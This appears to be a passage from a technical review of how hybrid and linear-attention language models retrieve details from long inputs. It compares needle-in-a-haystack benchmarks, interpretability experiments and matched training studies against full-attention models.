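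*The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) reports a similar concentration in models trained as hybrids from the start. In its test, a story of 17 facts states that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden, and the model must say where the ball is. This takes two lookups, because the model has to find "Alice" first and then use that name as the key to find the place. The researchers took the internal representation at the last token, just before the layer that turns the key into an answer, and moved it into the model's processing of a different story. The answer shifted towards the place where the new story puts Alice.

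In Nvidia's Nemotron-H, the changes in just eight heads of that layer reproduced nearly the whole shift, and in a Granite hybrid, eight heads reproduced about 70%. The linear-attention layers before the reader carried the key there. When the researchers replaced the outputs of selected layers with outputs from a run about Bob, part of the search moved from Alice's place to Bob's. This agrees with the query-building result, which came from a different task and a partly different set of models.

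### What happens when the attention layers are off

If a few attention heads find the detail, disabling attention should destroy retrieval. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, tested this on RecurrentGemma 2B and 9B and on Jamba-Mini-1.6, three hybrids with recurrent layers that keep a fixed-size state. They gave each model 100 needle prompts of up to 4,096 tokens and disabled more and more attention heads, starting with the least focused. With no heads left, all three models scored 0%. Giving them the text and question twice, a method that helps purely recurrent models, did not restore retrieval. Michalak and Abreu conclude that retrieval depends exclusively on attention.

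The 0% result is weaker evidence that attention layers specialise in retrieval than it appears. RecurrentGemma's attention layers cover only a window of 2,048 tokens, so just one of the three models has full attention. Without any attention heads, Jamba's score on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, also fell by about 42 points, so it might have failed a needle test for several reasons. But its score on GLUE, a set of simpler language tasks, fell by only about 7 points, so it could still process text. Removing only some of the heads gives better evidence. With 5 of the 32 heads in each attention layer, Jamba kept near-perfect retrieval and lost only 6 points on MMLU.

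Michalak and Abreu also controlled which tokens RecurrentGemma-2B could attend to while it wrote its answer. The unmodified model scored 50%. When they hid the needle's tokens, the score dropped to 4%. When they hid everything except the needle, it rose to 86%, so the other text had been interfering with retrieval. Replacing the individual attention weights on the needle's tokens with their average brought the score back down to 4%, so the model needed the right weights on those tokens as well as access to them.

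Kale and colleagues object to testing a model by removing parts of it, because that puts the model in a state it never reaches in normal use. The hybrids they studied have between two and eight recurrent layers after the last attention layer. Instead of deleting the states in those layers, they replaced them with states from a story in which Alice and Bob had swapped places. If the layers only passed the finished answer along, the replacement should have made no difference. In four of seven hybrids, it raised the odds of the place given in the swapped story by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7.

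So "exclusively" is too strong, but in practice attention still decided the answer, since the swap changed the odds without changing which place was most likely. The effect was close to zero when the answers were room numbers instead of places. If that holds more widely, the recurrent layers offer very little backup for a notice period or an account number. The test also used stories of only 17 facts. It is unclear why three of the seven hybrids showed no effect. One of the four that did show an effect was a smaller version, made by Nvidia, of one of the three that did not.

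### How training forms the readers

A hybrid's full-attention layers have to learn long-range retrieval, and the layers around them affect how quickly they learn it. Qiao and colleagues trained one small model with only full attention and six small hybrids from scratch on inputs of 16,000 tokens. In the hybrids, every second layer used a form of attention that needed less computation, either a sliding window of 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens or one of three kinds of linear attention.

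They first checked which layers carry information over long distances. At test time, they limited one kind of layer to roughly the last 2,048 tokens and measured how well the model predicted words that depend on distant text. Limiting the full-attention layers made these predictions much worse in every hybrid, but limiting the other layers made little difference, even for Gated DeltaNet, whose state could in principle carry information from the start of the text.

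A second test supports the same conclusion. The researchers hid one of eight possible numbers in the input and trained a simple classifier to identify it from the last token's representation after each layer. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. In the Gated DeltaNet hybrid, the classifier was right 27% of the time after layer 8, a linear-attention layer, and 74% of the time after layer 9, a full-attention layer. Accuracy also rose steeply in the middle layers of the model with only full attention, but every layer in that model could contribute.

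The full-attention layers learned to retrieve later in the hybrid with 2,048-token sliding windows than in the other hybrids, even though larger windows let each sliding-window layer see more of the text. In a training run of 4,000 steps, its strongest retrieval head received little useful training until about step 1,500, while heads in the models with smaller windows started much earlier. Qiao and colleagues call this Large-Window Laziness. They argue that a full-attention layer learns to search far back only if doing so improves the next prediction, and a 2,048-token window already covers most of the text that helps. In support, they measured the influence of earlier tokens on the prediction in Llama-3.1-8B and found that it levelled off beyond about 2,048 tokens.

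This delay is not necessarily a lasting defect. With more training, the differences shrank and the hybrids approached the level of the full-attention model. The largest models had only 0.66 billion parameters, and commercial training runs are far longer, so the delay may have disappeared by the time a large model is released. It matters more for anyone training a hybrid on a small budget, and it is an argument for very short windows, like the 128 tokens in MiMo-V2-Flash.

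Recall also depends on where the attention layers sit. *Probing Hybrid Language Models for In-Context Recall*, a study from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, compares 340-million-parameter hybrids with different placements of these layers. Some placements produced models that could recall details from their input and others did not, but standard language-modelling scores stayed about the same, so a developer who watched only those scores would miss the failure. In the hybrids that could recall details, the answer became readable at the final position abruptly at a particular layer, much as it did at layer 19 of Qwen3.5-9B. A small set of heads was responsible, both in these models and in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-Hybrid.

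### What the search matches on

A query can look up a detail by its content ("the box with the hat") or by its place in a list ("the fourth box"). In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) used transplants between prompts to measure how much 22 open-weight models rely on each. The balance depended on the signal that marks token positions. Models that apply the usual signal, rotary position encoding, identically in every layer relied more on order, while models that vary it between layers or leave it out of some relied more on content.

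The 22 models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also tested checkpoints that Qiao and colleagues had released. Two of these alternate layers that use 128-token windows with full-attention layers, and differ only in whether the full-attention layers get the position signal. On 16,000-token inputs, leaving the signal out raised the score for returning several values stored under one key from 44% to 81%.

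But the same change lowered accuracy when the model had to choose between similar labels. The input contained four needles, each labelled with four hyphenated words, and the model had to retrieve the value of one needle. When the labels had two words in common, accuracy was 75% with the signal and 57% without it. A model with full attention and the signal in every layer reached 85%. At 32,000 tokens, 82% to 94% of the wrong answers from the model without the signal were values that belonged to one of the other labels.

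A contract file may contain separate termination clauses for the supplier, the customer and a guarantor. A model that confuses them returns a real clause, correctly quoted, about the wrong party. The reviewer has less reason to suspect this error than if the model had returned nonsense.

It is uncertain how far this applies to hybrids with linear attention, since Enouen and Galhotra looked only briefly at three. Qwen3.5-4B resembled the models with a uniform position signal, while Granite 4.0 1B and RecurrentGemma-2B fell near the border between the groups. For those two, nearly half of the predictions after a transplant matched none of the patterns they were looking for, so part of how these models search remains unexplained.

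### Few readers and uneven redundancy

Because retrieval depends on a few layers, damage to those layers harms retrieval more than the same damage elsewhere. Further training may cause such damage. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) is about hybrids that lose long-range recall after fine-tuning on step-by-step reasoning.

Some models can still find a detail without the blocks that normally build the query. Zeng and colleagues removed these blocks from eight hybrids and measured how often the models answered correctly. The accuracies below are averages over three prompt formats. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token, which in mixture-of-experts models are only a fraction of the total.

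| Model | Active parameters | Full-attention layers | Accuracy without query-building blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.8 billion | 6 of 24 | 0.06 |
| Granite 4.0 1B | 1 billion | 4 of 40 | 0.00 |
| Granite 4.0 7B | about 1 billion | 4 of 40 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2 billion | 6 of 24 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 3 billion | 10 of 40 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 8 of 32 | 0.94 |
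| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 8 of 32 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 16 of 64 | 1.00 |

In this table, redundancy fits active parameters better than total size. Every model with 3 billion or fewer active parameters fell to 0.41 or below, and every model with 4 billion or more stayed above 0.9, whereas the largest model by total size dropped to 0.34. This may be a coincidence, since there are only eight models from two families. Zeng and colleagues leave the comparison between mixture-of-experts and ordinary models to later work.

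In the 27-billion-parameter model, different blocks build the queries for different full-attention layers, so these layers find the detail partly independently. In the four smaller Qwen3.5 models, one block shapes the queries of three full-attention layers. In the 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions, the later of these layers can mostly find the detail without that block, because the linear-attention blocks after it contain a weaker signal of what the question asked for.

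None of these experiments covers models like DeepSeek-V4 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, which have no full-attention layers and in which a lookup also depends on the indexer.

Redundancy also makes damage harder to detect. Qwen3.5-9B still scored 1.00 on the mango questions after its main reader had stopped finding the entry, so a test that counted only right and wrong answers would have shown no change. The model's margin in favour of the right value had halved, but that was still enough with eight entries. Zeng and colleagues did not test whether the smaller margin would be enough in a 250,000-token contract file.

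## What do needle-in-a-haystack tests measure, and what do they miss?

Searching eight dictionary entries is easy. A needle test can extend the same kind of lookup to any length by adding filler. Near-perfect scores are common, but they are much weaker evidence that a model reads long inputs reliably than people often assume.

### How the test works

The earliest needle-in-a-haystack tests hid a passkey in repetitive text, according to *NeedleBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). In 2023 Gregory Kamradt switched to personal essays as filler and tested inputs of up to 200,000 tokens, and most later versions follow his procedure. The tester writes a short piece of text (the needle), cuts the filler to a chosen length, inserts the needle at a chosen depth, such as 80% of the way through, and puts a question at the end. *NeedleBench* uses invented facts, such as a legendary shard hidden on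 a fictional island, so that the model can't answer from its training. In principle anything can serve as a needle, and *LongGuard* (2026) hides unsafe text to test safety classifiers.

A typical prompt looks like this:

> Somewhere in this text is a secret number for a city. Remember it, because a question will follow.
>
> [about 100,000 tokens of essays]
>
> The secret number for Lisbon is 4071836.
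>
> [about 25,000 tokens of essays]
>
> Which secret number does the text give for Lisbon? The secret number for Lisbon is

The wording is invented, but the format is that of *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test suite from Nvidia. *RULER* ends each prompt with an unfinished sentence so that the model completes it instead of refusing or explaining. The opening lines also help the model because they specify what kind of detail to remember before the filler starts, so a layer with a fixed-size state can prioritize the number when it arrives. A reviewer who pastes in a contract file and then asks about termination gives the model no such warning.

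The tester repeats this for every combination of length and depth, and plots the accuracies as a grid. Li and colleagues then average over the grid:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{|C|\,|D|\,R} \sum_{c \in C} \sum_{d \in D} \sum_{r=1}^{R} s_{c,d,r}$$

*C* is the set of lengths, *D* is the set of depths, and *R* is the number of repetitions, which is set to ten. *s* is 100 if the answer contains one of the expected keywords and 0 otherwise.

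An average score can hide failures at particular lengths and depths. In a test with 8 lengths and 11 depths, a model that fails at every depth of the longest input but passes everywhere else still scores 87.5%. If it fails at only one depth of the longest input, it scores 98.9%, though that depth could be where the information a user needs is located. RULER reports one score per length with no breakdown by depth, which Hsieh and colleagues list as a limitation.

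### RULER's harder versions

RULER has 13 tasks. Eight are needle tests of increasing difficulty, and the other five cover abilities that a needle test doesn't reach.

| Task | What the input contains | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Single needle 1 | a few short sentences repeated as filler; the needle is a 7-digit number | retrieval |
| Single needle 2 | essays as filler; a 7-digit number | retrieval |
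| Single needle 3 | essays; a 32-digit identifier | retrieval and exact copying |
| Several keys 1 | essays with four needles, of which the question concerns one | retrieval among distractors |
| Several keys 2 | nothing but needles | retrieval among distractors |
| Several keys 3 | nothing but needles, with identifiers as both keys and values | retrieval among distractors, exact copying |
| Several values | four values for the same key, all wanted | complete retrieval |
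| Several queries | four keys, all wanted | complete retrieval |
| Variable tracing | a chain of five variable names | repeated retrieval |
| Common words | a long word list | aggregation |
| Frequent words | a long list of made-up words | aggregation |
| Question answering (2 tasks) | the paragraphs with the answer, among unrelated ones | retrieval and reading |

Part of the drop in accuracy between the second and third single-needle variants may come from errors in copying the answer rather than in finding the needle. Suppose a model has found the needle and copies each character correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others. It would then get the 7-digit number in variant 2 right 93% of the time, but the 32-digit identifier in variant 3 only 72% of the time.

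Variable tracing is a chain of lookups. The input sets one variable to a number, sets a second variable equal to the first, and so on for four steps, and the model has to list all five variable names. In common-words extraction, ten words occur 30 times each, every other word occurs three times, and the model must name the ten. There is no needle, so the model has to combine evidence from the whole input, which is called aggregation. A good aggregation score is weak evidence of retrieval ability, because a fixed-size state might keep rough totals quite well after losing the individual tokens.

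RULER's headline score is the plain average of its 13 tasks, so it can hide failure on any one of them. A model that failed one retrieval task completely and scored perfectly on the rest would still get 92%. When Hsieh and colleagues ran the suite in 2024, only about half of the 17 models they tested stayed above their pass mark at 32,000 tokens, although all 17 were advertised as supporting at least that length and nearly all did almost perfectly on the plain needle test. Those models are now outdated, but the advice to look at tasks separately still holds. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model whose usable length depended on the task. It kept perfect retrieval up to 28,000 tokens in a four-needle test and at least 90% on aggregation, but its accuracy at tracking something through six steps fell to about 30% by 16,000 tokens.

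### What a plain needle leaves out

In the Lisbon example, the question repeats the needle almost word for word, but the reviewer may ask about ending the agreement when the clause says that the supplier may withdraw forthwith. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) introduced a needle test without such overlaps. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example item in which the needle places a character called Yuki next door to the Semper Opera House, and the question is who has been to Dresden. The needle and the question share no distinctive words, so answering requires knowing that the opera house is in Dresden.

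Small models do badly on this. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.7% at 4,000 tokens and 17.2% at 32,000, while Qwen3-4B fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. On a question-answering task in the same comparison, Qwen2.5-7B fell only from 86.4% to 77.0%. Both models use full attention, so the whole needle was still in the cache when they missed it. Both are far weaker than the current best models, and their scores don't indicate how a frontier model would do.

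NoLiMa also mixes retrieval with general knowledge. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber found that 72.4% of NoLiMa's items require outside facts, so a small model may fail because it doesn't know the opera house. They therefore wrote needles that all answer the same question, some worded more like the question than others, and tested 18 models on them. With short inputs, the stronger models handled even the needles worded least like the question. As the inputs grew, accuracy fell faster for these needles than for the closely worded ones. The question and needle stayed the same, so the added text must have caused the decline.

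*Context Rot* comes from Chroma, which sells a retrieval database and so has a commercial interest in concluding that prompts should contain less text. But Chroma published the code, and RULER's results on distractors point the same way.

A distractor is a passage that resembles the needle but doesn't answer the question. Hong and colleagues asked for the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate, which was to write every week. Their four distractors each changed one detail: the advice came from a professor, it was the worst advice, it dated from high school, or the narrator no longer believed in it. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew with input length. They present most of their results in charts, without exact figures. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) attributes this kind of decline more to competing text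 than to length.

When they failed, GPT models often gave a confident wrong answer, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 tended to say they could find no answer. Abstaining is usually safer, but not for the contract reviewer, who needs to know whether a clause exists and worries that the model will report finding none when there is one. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and they may fail differently.

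Multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR) is an extreme test of how well a model handles distractors. In a long conversation, the user makes several nearly identical requests, and the model has to return the reply to a particular one. For example, the user might ask for a poem about the sea five times, then ask to see the third poem again. All five match the request equally well by content, so the model also has to keep track of their order. A contract file poses the same problem if three amendments each restate the termination clause and only the last one is in force. RULER includes a roughly similar test, in which the input consists entirely of needles. This lowered the score of Yi-34B, a 2023 model, by about 40 points at 256,000 tokens. The model often returned a value located near the correct one in the input.

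A plain needle test always contains the answer, so it doesn't measure whether a model can tell when a detail is missing. A model that always returned the closest match would pass perfectly, but it would also produce a termination clause for a contract that has none. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests a related skill by giving the model a document and a copy with parts removed, then asking what is missing. Attention seems poorly suited to this because an omitted line has no key for a query to match.

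The scores depend heavily on the material. In the figures that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, Gemini-2.5-flash with thinking on scored 95.4 on number sequences and 87.3 on poems, but 30.9 on GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to software. Its average of 71.2 was still the highest on the leaderboard for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* in mid-2026. That leaderboard covers 14 models, and the top ones date from 2025, so it doesn't measure what current models can do. The task also differs from the reviewer's, because she has no complete copy to compare with.

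### When an easy pass misleads

This would matter little if models that did well on plain needles also did well on realistic material. *Alleviating Forgetfulness of Linear Attention by Hybrid Sparse Attention* (He and Garner, 2025) compares the two directly. He and Garner trained two 1.4-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens, one with only Gated DeltaNet layers and one with only full attention. They tested both on RULER's three single-needle variants at 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, and on six question-answering tasks over realistic passages of up to 4,000 tokens.

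| Test | Gated DeltaNet (%) | Full attention (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Needles, average of nine settings | 88.9 | 91.4 |
| Needle variant 3 at 4,000 tokens | 49.0 | 64.8 |
| Question answering, average of six tasks | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| FDA | 21.0 | 38.8 |
| SWDE | 25.8 | 34.9 |
| SQuAD | 35.0 | 37.6 |
| DROP | 20.8 | 21.7 |
| Natural Questions | 18.0 | 16.2 |
| TriviaQA | 56.5 | 55.9 |

Gated DeltaNet reached 97% of the full-attention model's score on needle tests, but only 86% on question answering. Two tasks, FDA and SWDE, account for nearly all of the question-answering gap. Both require extracting particular fields from documents or web pages, which is close to what the reviewer wants. On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, Gated DeltaNet scored slightly higher than the full-attention model, perhaps because general knowledge is often enough to answer the questions. An average over realistic tasks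 can therefore understate a retrieval problem, just as an average over easy needles can.

Pure Gated DeltaNet even has a higher needle average than the study's hybrid with full attention, which scored 86.8 but did far better on question answering, at 37.9. Some needle results do reveal the weakness. Variant 3 at 4,000 tokens shows a gap of nearly 16 points, and in smaller models with 0.4 billion parameters the needle averages were 51.7 and 75.1. The weakness becomes harder to detect when the test is easy enough for both designs to pass most of it.

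Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, found the same pattern in much larger training runs, with models of up to 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. At 500 tokens, all 24 combinations of design and size scored at least 99.4% on single needles. He then replaced the needle with five plain statements of people's birth years, spread through Wikipedia text, and asked for one of the years. With no filler, every model scored at least 99.1%. With 500 tokens of filler, the full-attention models scored at least 99.5%, while the linear-attention models scored between 72% and 98%. With 2,000 tokens, even the best linear model with 8 billion parameters scored 68%, against more than 97% for both full-attention models of that size. The runs included no hybr
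id models.

Five names and years would easily fit into the state, so capacity doesn't explain the result. Allen-Zhu's explanation is that a sentence about a magic number stands out from an essay, which marks it as worth keeping, whereas a birth year looks like everything else in an encyclopedia. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) had already argued that needles are easier to retrieve because they are unrelated to the surrounding text. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) adds more direct evidence from Mamba, a model with a fixed-size state. Each prompt names a person and then lists a phone book. Mamba retrieved the number much better when the right entry was flagged as relevant, although the task was otherwise the same.

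The explanation is plausible for linear attention, but Allen-Zhu's comparison doesn't isolate it, because the statement in the birth-year task both blends in and has four rivals, unlike the one in the needle test. The rivals don't hurt performance without filler, but they might with it. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, standing out did not reliably help. Among essays, needles about research papers were easier to find than needles about writing, but among research papers, the needle's topic made almost no difference. All 18 models also did better when the filler's sentences were shuffled, which should make an inserted sentence less conspicuous. Those were mostly commercial models with undisclosed designs, so the two sets of results may not conflict.

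Synthetic tests are still useful. Zeng and colleagues chose their dictionary task because it isolates retrieval from knowledge and reasoning, and because they could change the question and nothing else. A test on real contracts allows neither. Synthetic test results can also agree with more realistic measures. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) reports that RULER scores correlated closely with scores on HELMET, a suite that includes question answering and other applied tasks. But the models there were weak and early in their training, so they were presumably far from a perfect score on any of the tests. Once most models pass, their scores differ too little for the correlation to be informative.

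### Four causes of a wrong answer

Suppose a model wrongly tells the reviewer that her file contains no termination clause. The model may have failed to retain the clause, locate it, use it, or give its answer in the right form. A needle score counts all of these as the same failure, though only the first is specific to models that compress earlier context. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) similarly criticizes long-context benchmarks in general for reporting a model's score but not where its attention went.

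With full attention, the cache still holds an entry for every token of the clause, so the reviewer can rule out loss as the cause of a wrong answer. With linear attention, the obvious explanation is that the state lost the detail, as seems to have happened with Allen-Zhu's birth years. But a wrong answer doesn't prove this, because the state may contain the detail in a form that the rest of the model fails to read. *Beyond State Capacity* therefore examines storage and readout separately.

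Failures to locate a detail are easier to recognise because the wrong answer often comes from somewhere else in the input, as with Yi-34B's neighbouring values. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) makes the distinction measurable with a version of NoLiMa in which the model must also cite the lines that support its answer. A wrong answer with the right citation means that the model found the needle but failed to use it correctly, while a right answer with a wrong citation may be a guess. If the reviewer already suspects page 312, she can also give the model that page alone. If it still says there is no termination clause, the other 499 pages did not cause the error.

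Some details reach the model but don't affect its answer. Hsieh and colleagues saw this in common-words extraction, where a Mistral model sometimes ignored the list and answered with "the", "an" and "a", the most common words in English. Li and colleagues use the term "under-thinking" for reasoning models that stop too early even though the input contains the information they need. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) describes models that find the evidence but still do worse as the input grows.

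Allen-Zhu's work contains the clearest case, because the test is only about 100 tokens long. Three sentences give people's birth years, three more each state that another person was born in the same year as one of them, and the question asks for the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years would be right 33% of the time, and nearly every model scored close to that, with or without full attention. The best reached about 50%. If Allen-Zhu had run this test only with thousands of tokens of filler, the scores would have looked like a memory problem.

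Answers in the wrong form are hard to score. An identifier with one digit missing counts as a complete failure, although the model plainly found it. Keyword matching can also pass an answer that lists every number in the text, because the right one is among them. Refusals can distort scores too. They were rare in Hong and colleagues' needle tests, at 69 of 194,480 calls. But when the same researchers asked models to copy a long run of repeated words, a content filter caused GPT-3.5 Turbo to produce nothing in 60% of cases, and they dropped the model from the results. If they had scored the blanks as errors, the model would have seemed unable to copy text it had never tried to copy.

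## Do hybrid models retrieve less reliably than full-attention models?

Hybrid models retrieved about as well as full-attention models, or slightly better, in several comparisons where both were trained at the same size on the same data and only the attention layers differed. This is the cleanest test because a hybrid's failures may not come from its design. If a hybrid misses the termination clause in a contract, for example, a full-attention model trained on the same text might have missed it too. The clearest deficits appeared when developers converted a model trained with full attention into a hybrid.

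### Both designs trained from scratch

The comparison with the most designs is *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* by Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025). They trained 72 models with a context window of 4,096 tokens, half with 340 million parameters and half with 1.3 billion. The models used six kinds of linear attention, either alone or with one full-attention layer for every 24, 12, 6 or 3 linear layers. The smaller models recalled too little for a useful comparison.

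The table shows scores on RULER, the 13-task suite, where 1 is perfect. The middle column is the average score for four of the six kinds of linear attention.

| Linear layers per full-attention layer | Average of four kinds | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|
| No full-attention layers | 0.256 | 0.356 |
| 24 | 0.338 | 0.341 |
| 12 | 0.340 | 0.352 |
| 6 | 0.390 | 0.425 |
| 3 | 0.397 | 0.436 |
| Full attention only | 0.423 | – |

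Average general language scores stayed between 0.472 and 0.480 at every setting that included linear layers, so a developer who looked only at these scores would see no reason to prefer 3:1 to 24:1.

The kind of linear layer mattered about as much as the ratio. GLA, which has learned gates but no delta rule, never scored above 0.332 in this comparison. RetNet, in which old content fades at a fixed rate, recalled almost nothing even with full-attention layers added. A layer's recall on its own poorly predicts its recall in a hybrid. For example, HGRN-2, another gated layer, scored 0.203 alone and 0.434 at 6:1.

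The upward trend is fairly convincing, but the claim that the best hybrids match full attention is less so. Wang and colleagues compare the best of several ratios with a single full-attention model, which favours the hybrids. The full-attention average also looks wrong. Weighting the published task scores by the number of RULER tasks in each group reproduces the published average for each of the four hybrids listed, but gives 0.390 for the full-attention model instead of 0.423. The scores are noisy too. DeltaNet scored 0.417 at 24:1 but 0.352 at 12:1, with twice as many full-attention layers.

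Models with similar averages also had different strengths. On single needles, the 3:1 Gated DeltaNet hybrid scored 0.875 and the full-attention model scored 0.559, which is a low baseline. On question answering, which is closer to what the contract reviewer needs, the hybrid scored 0.300 and the full-attention model 0.412. The pattern was reversed in He and Garner's models, where the hybrid with full attention did worse than full attention on needles but better on realistic questions.

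Xiaomi ran a stronger test before it built MiMo-V2-Flash. It trained 32-billion-parameter models on 250 billion tokens with inputs of 8,192 tokens, then on 40 billion more with inputs of 32,768. One model used full attention throughout. The others mixed full-attention layers with sliding-window layers, using windows of 128 or 512 tokens. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* gives these long-context scores:

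| Test | Full attention | Hybrid, 128-token window | Hybrid, 512-token window |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER at 32,000 tokens | 89.4 | 89.4 | 84.7 |
| NoLiMa | 49.7 | 51.2 | 38.5 |
| MRCR | 32.5 | 34.4 | 19.6 |
| GSM-Infinite | 12.3 | 17.3 | 17.2 |

These results are the strongest evidence for hybrids. The models are much larger than those of Wang and colleagues. The tests include NoLiMa, where the question and the needle share no distinctive words, and MRCR, where the model must pick one of several near-identical items. The 128-token hybrid matched or beat full attention on all four tests.

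The better hybrid leads the full-attention model by less than 2 points on NoLiMa and MRCR, which is too little to show that hybrids retrieve better. The two hybrids differ by much more, about 13 points on NoLiMa and 15 on MRCR, though they scored about the same on general benchmarks before the training on longer inputs. Xiaomi suspects that a 512-token window handles some of the long-range dependencies that the full-attention layers should learn, much like the Large-Window Laziness that Qiao and colleagues saw in small models. The experiment did not test this explanation separately.

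Moonshot also reports that Kimi Linear did better than full attention in a matched comparison. Both companies were explaining designs they had decided to release, so they had a reason to publish favourable results. Xiaomi's test also stops at 32,000 tokens, about an eighth of the contract file.

### Why Kwai's results point both ways

The *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, reports results at up to 128,000 tokens and appears to give two answers. Its researchers trained 1.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 400 billion tokens. Separately, they converted Qwen3-4B, a trained full-attention model, into several hybrids, then trained the original and the hybrids on another 85 billion tokens each. All the hybrids had three more efficient layers for every full-attention layer.

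| RULER length | From scratch: full | From scratch: linear hybrid | Difference | Converted: full | Converted: linear hybrid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 76.1 | 79.8 | +3.8 | 92.9 | 86.4 | −6.5 |
| 8,000 | 72.9 | 76.0 | +3.2 | 91.4 | 83.9 | −7.5 |
| 16,000 | 73.2 | 74.0 | +0.8 | 89.1 | 78.1 | −11.1 |
| 32,000 | 69.1 | 70.4 | +1.4 | 84.7 | 76.5 | −8.3 |
| 64,000 | 65.3 | 69.4 | +4.1 | 78.2 | 73.5 | −4.7 |
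| 128,000 | 48.8 | 59.9 | +11.1 | 65.9 | 68.0 | +2.1 |

The linear hybrid is ahead at every length when trained from scratch. When it is made by conversion instead, it is well behind up to 32,000 tokens, then catches up and is slightly ahead at the longest length.

The conversion itself probably explains much of the early deficit. The converted linear hybrid also did worse on short inputs, which don't require retrieving distant details. It scored 64.3 on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, compared with 71.8 for the full-attention version. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 72.4 compared with 82.8. Some of its RULER errors may therefore come from a general loss of ability.

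The catching up has a different cause. The full-attention models probably adapted badly to the longest inputs, which they saw only in the last stage of training. Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the full-attention version of Qwen3-4B lost 19 points and the linear hybrid lost 8.5. Linear layers can carry information from any distance, but that isn't needed to explain the reversal, because a hybrid with sliding-window layers caught up too. It was nearly 6 points behind full attention at 32,000 tokens and 0.4 ahead at 128,000, although its window layers drop everything older than the window. Window hybrids trained from scratch also beat full attention at 128,000 tokens.

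When trained from scratch, the full-attention model was also weaker than the linear hybrid in other ways. It finished training with a higher loss (average prediction error), 1.572 compared with 1.534, and did worse on mathematics. The hybrid's 11-point lead at 128,000 tokens is partly because the full-attention model had learned less from the same data.

The 2-point lead after conversion may be chance. The published 128,000-token scores are all consistent with about 40 prompts per task, and with so few prompts, two equally good models could easily differ by 2 points on the 13-task average. The 8-point deficit at 32,000 tokens is less likely to be chance.

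At 128,000 tokens, the models had similar average scores, 65.9 and 68.0, but differed widely on some tasks. Both converted models found the needle every time when there was only one. The linear hybrid did somewhat better than full attention with several needles, for example scoring 95.6 against 88.1 when the model had to return several values for one key. It did much better at variable tracing, which requires a chain of lookups (87.5 against 60.5), but much worse at frequent-word extraction (23.3 against 51.7). These last two differences almost cancel in the average.

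Two details make the experiment's results harder to generalize. The linear layers may differ between the settings, since the report lists Gated DeltaNet and the layer from Ring-Linear, another hybrid, as a single baseline. The training data also included sequences in the style of long-context benchmarks, which could have raised every model's RULER scores without improving performance on real documents.

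Kuaishou's own design did better than the linear hybrid. Kwai Summary Attention adds a summary token after every 8 text tokens, and later tokens can attend to these summaries and to nearby text at full resolution. Mixed with full-attention layers, it scored 86.7 at 32,000 tokens after conversion, against 84.7 for full attention, and 71.7 against 65.9 at 128,000, though it was 2 points behind at 64,000. So conversion need not lower the score by 8 points. But this hybrid got extra training to imitate the outputs of a full-attention model layer by layer, so the comparison with the other hybrids may not be fair. The model trained from scratch also needed its full-attention layers. With summary attention alone, it scored 39.3 at 128,000 tokens, compared with 65.4 for the mixture.

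### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

The Chinese developer MiniMax provides the best case against hybrids because it built a large one, sold access to it, and then abandoned the design. Its MiniMax-Text-01 combined full attention with Lightning Attention, a linear-attention layer whose memory of earlier tokens fades at a fixed rate. *MiniMax-01* (2025) reports early tests in which small hybrids with Lightning layers beat hybrids with sliding windows of 256 to 1,024 tokens on every measure, with the largest lead on needle tests. Both kinds of hybrid used full attention in every eighth layer.

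Sun led the pre-training of M2, a later MiniMax model. In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, he writes that the hybrid looked as good as full attention on the benchmarks everyone used at the time, including MMLU, the mathematics set MATH, and LongBench, a collection of long-document tasks. But at a larger scale it had clear deficits in multi-hop reasoning, where the model has to combine several facts to reach an answer. His team developed substitute measures for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them. They did not know whether those measures would still predict performance in a larger model, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses they hadn't thought to measure.

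Neither Sun's account nor the later report on M2 gives figures for the multi-hop deficit, so outsiders can't judge its size. The claim about benchmarks is easier to check. An experiment without hybrids shows that a model can lose almost all its ability to retrieve while its score on a standard benchmark falls only modestly. In *Sliding-window beats linear attention*, Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026) took Llama-3.1-8B, a full-attention model, and limited every layer to the first four tokens and the most recent 60. Its MMLU score fell from 65.4 to 60.6, while its average on most of the RULER tasks fell from 98.9 to 2.2.

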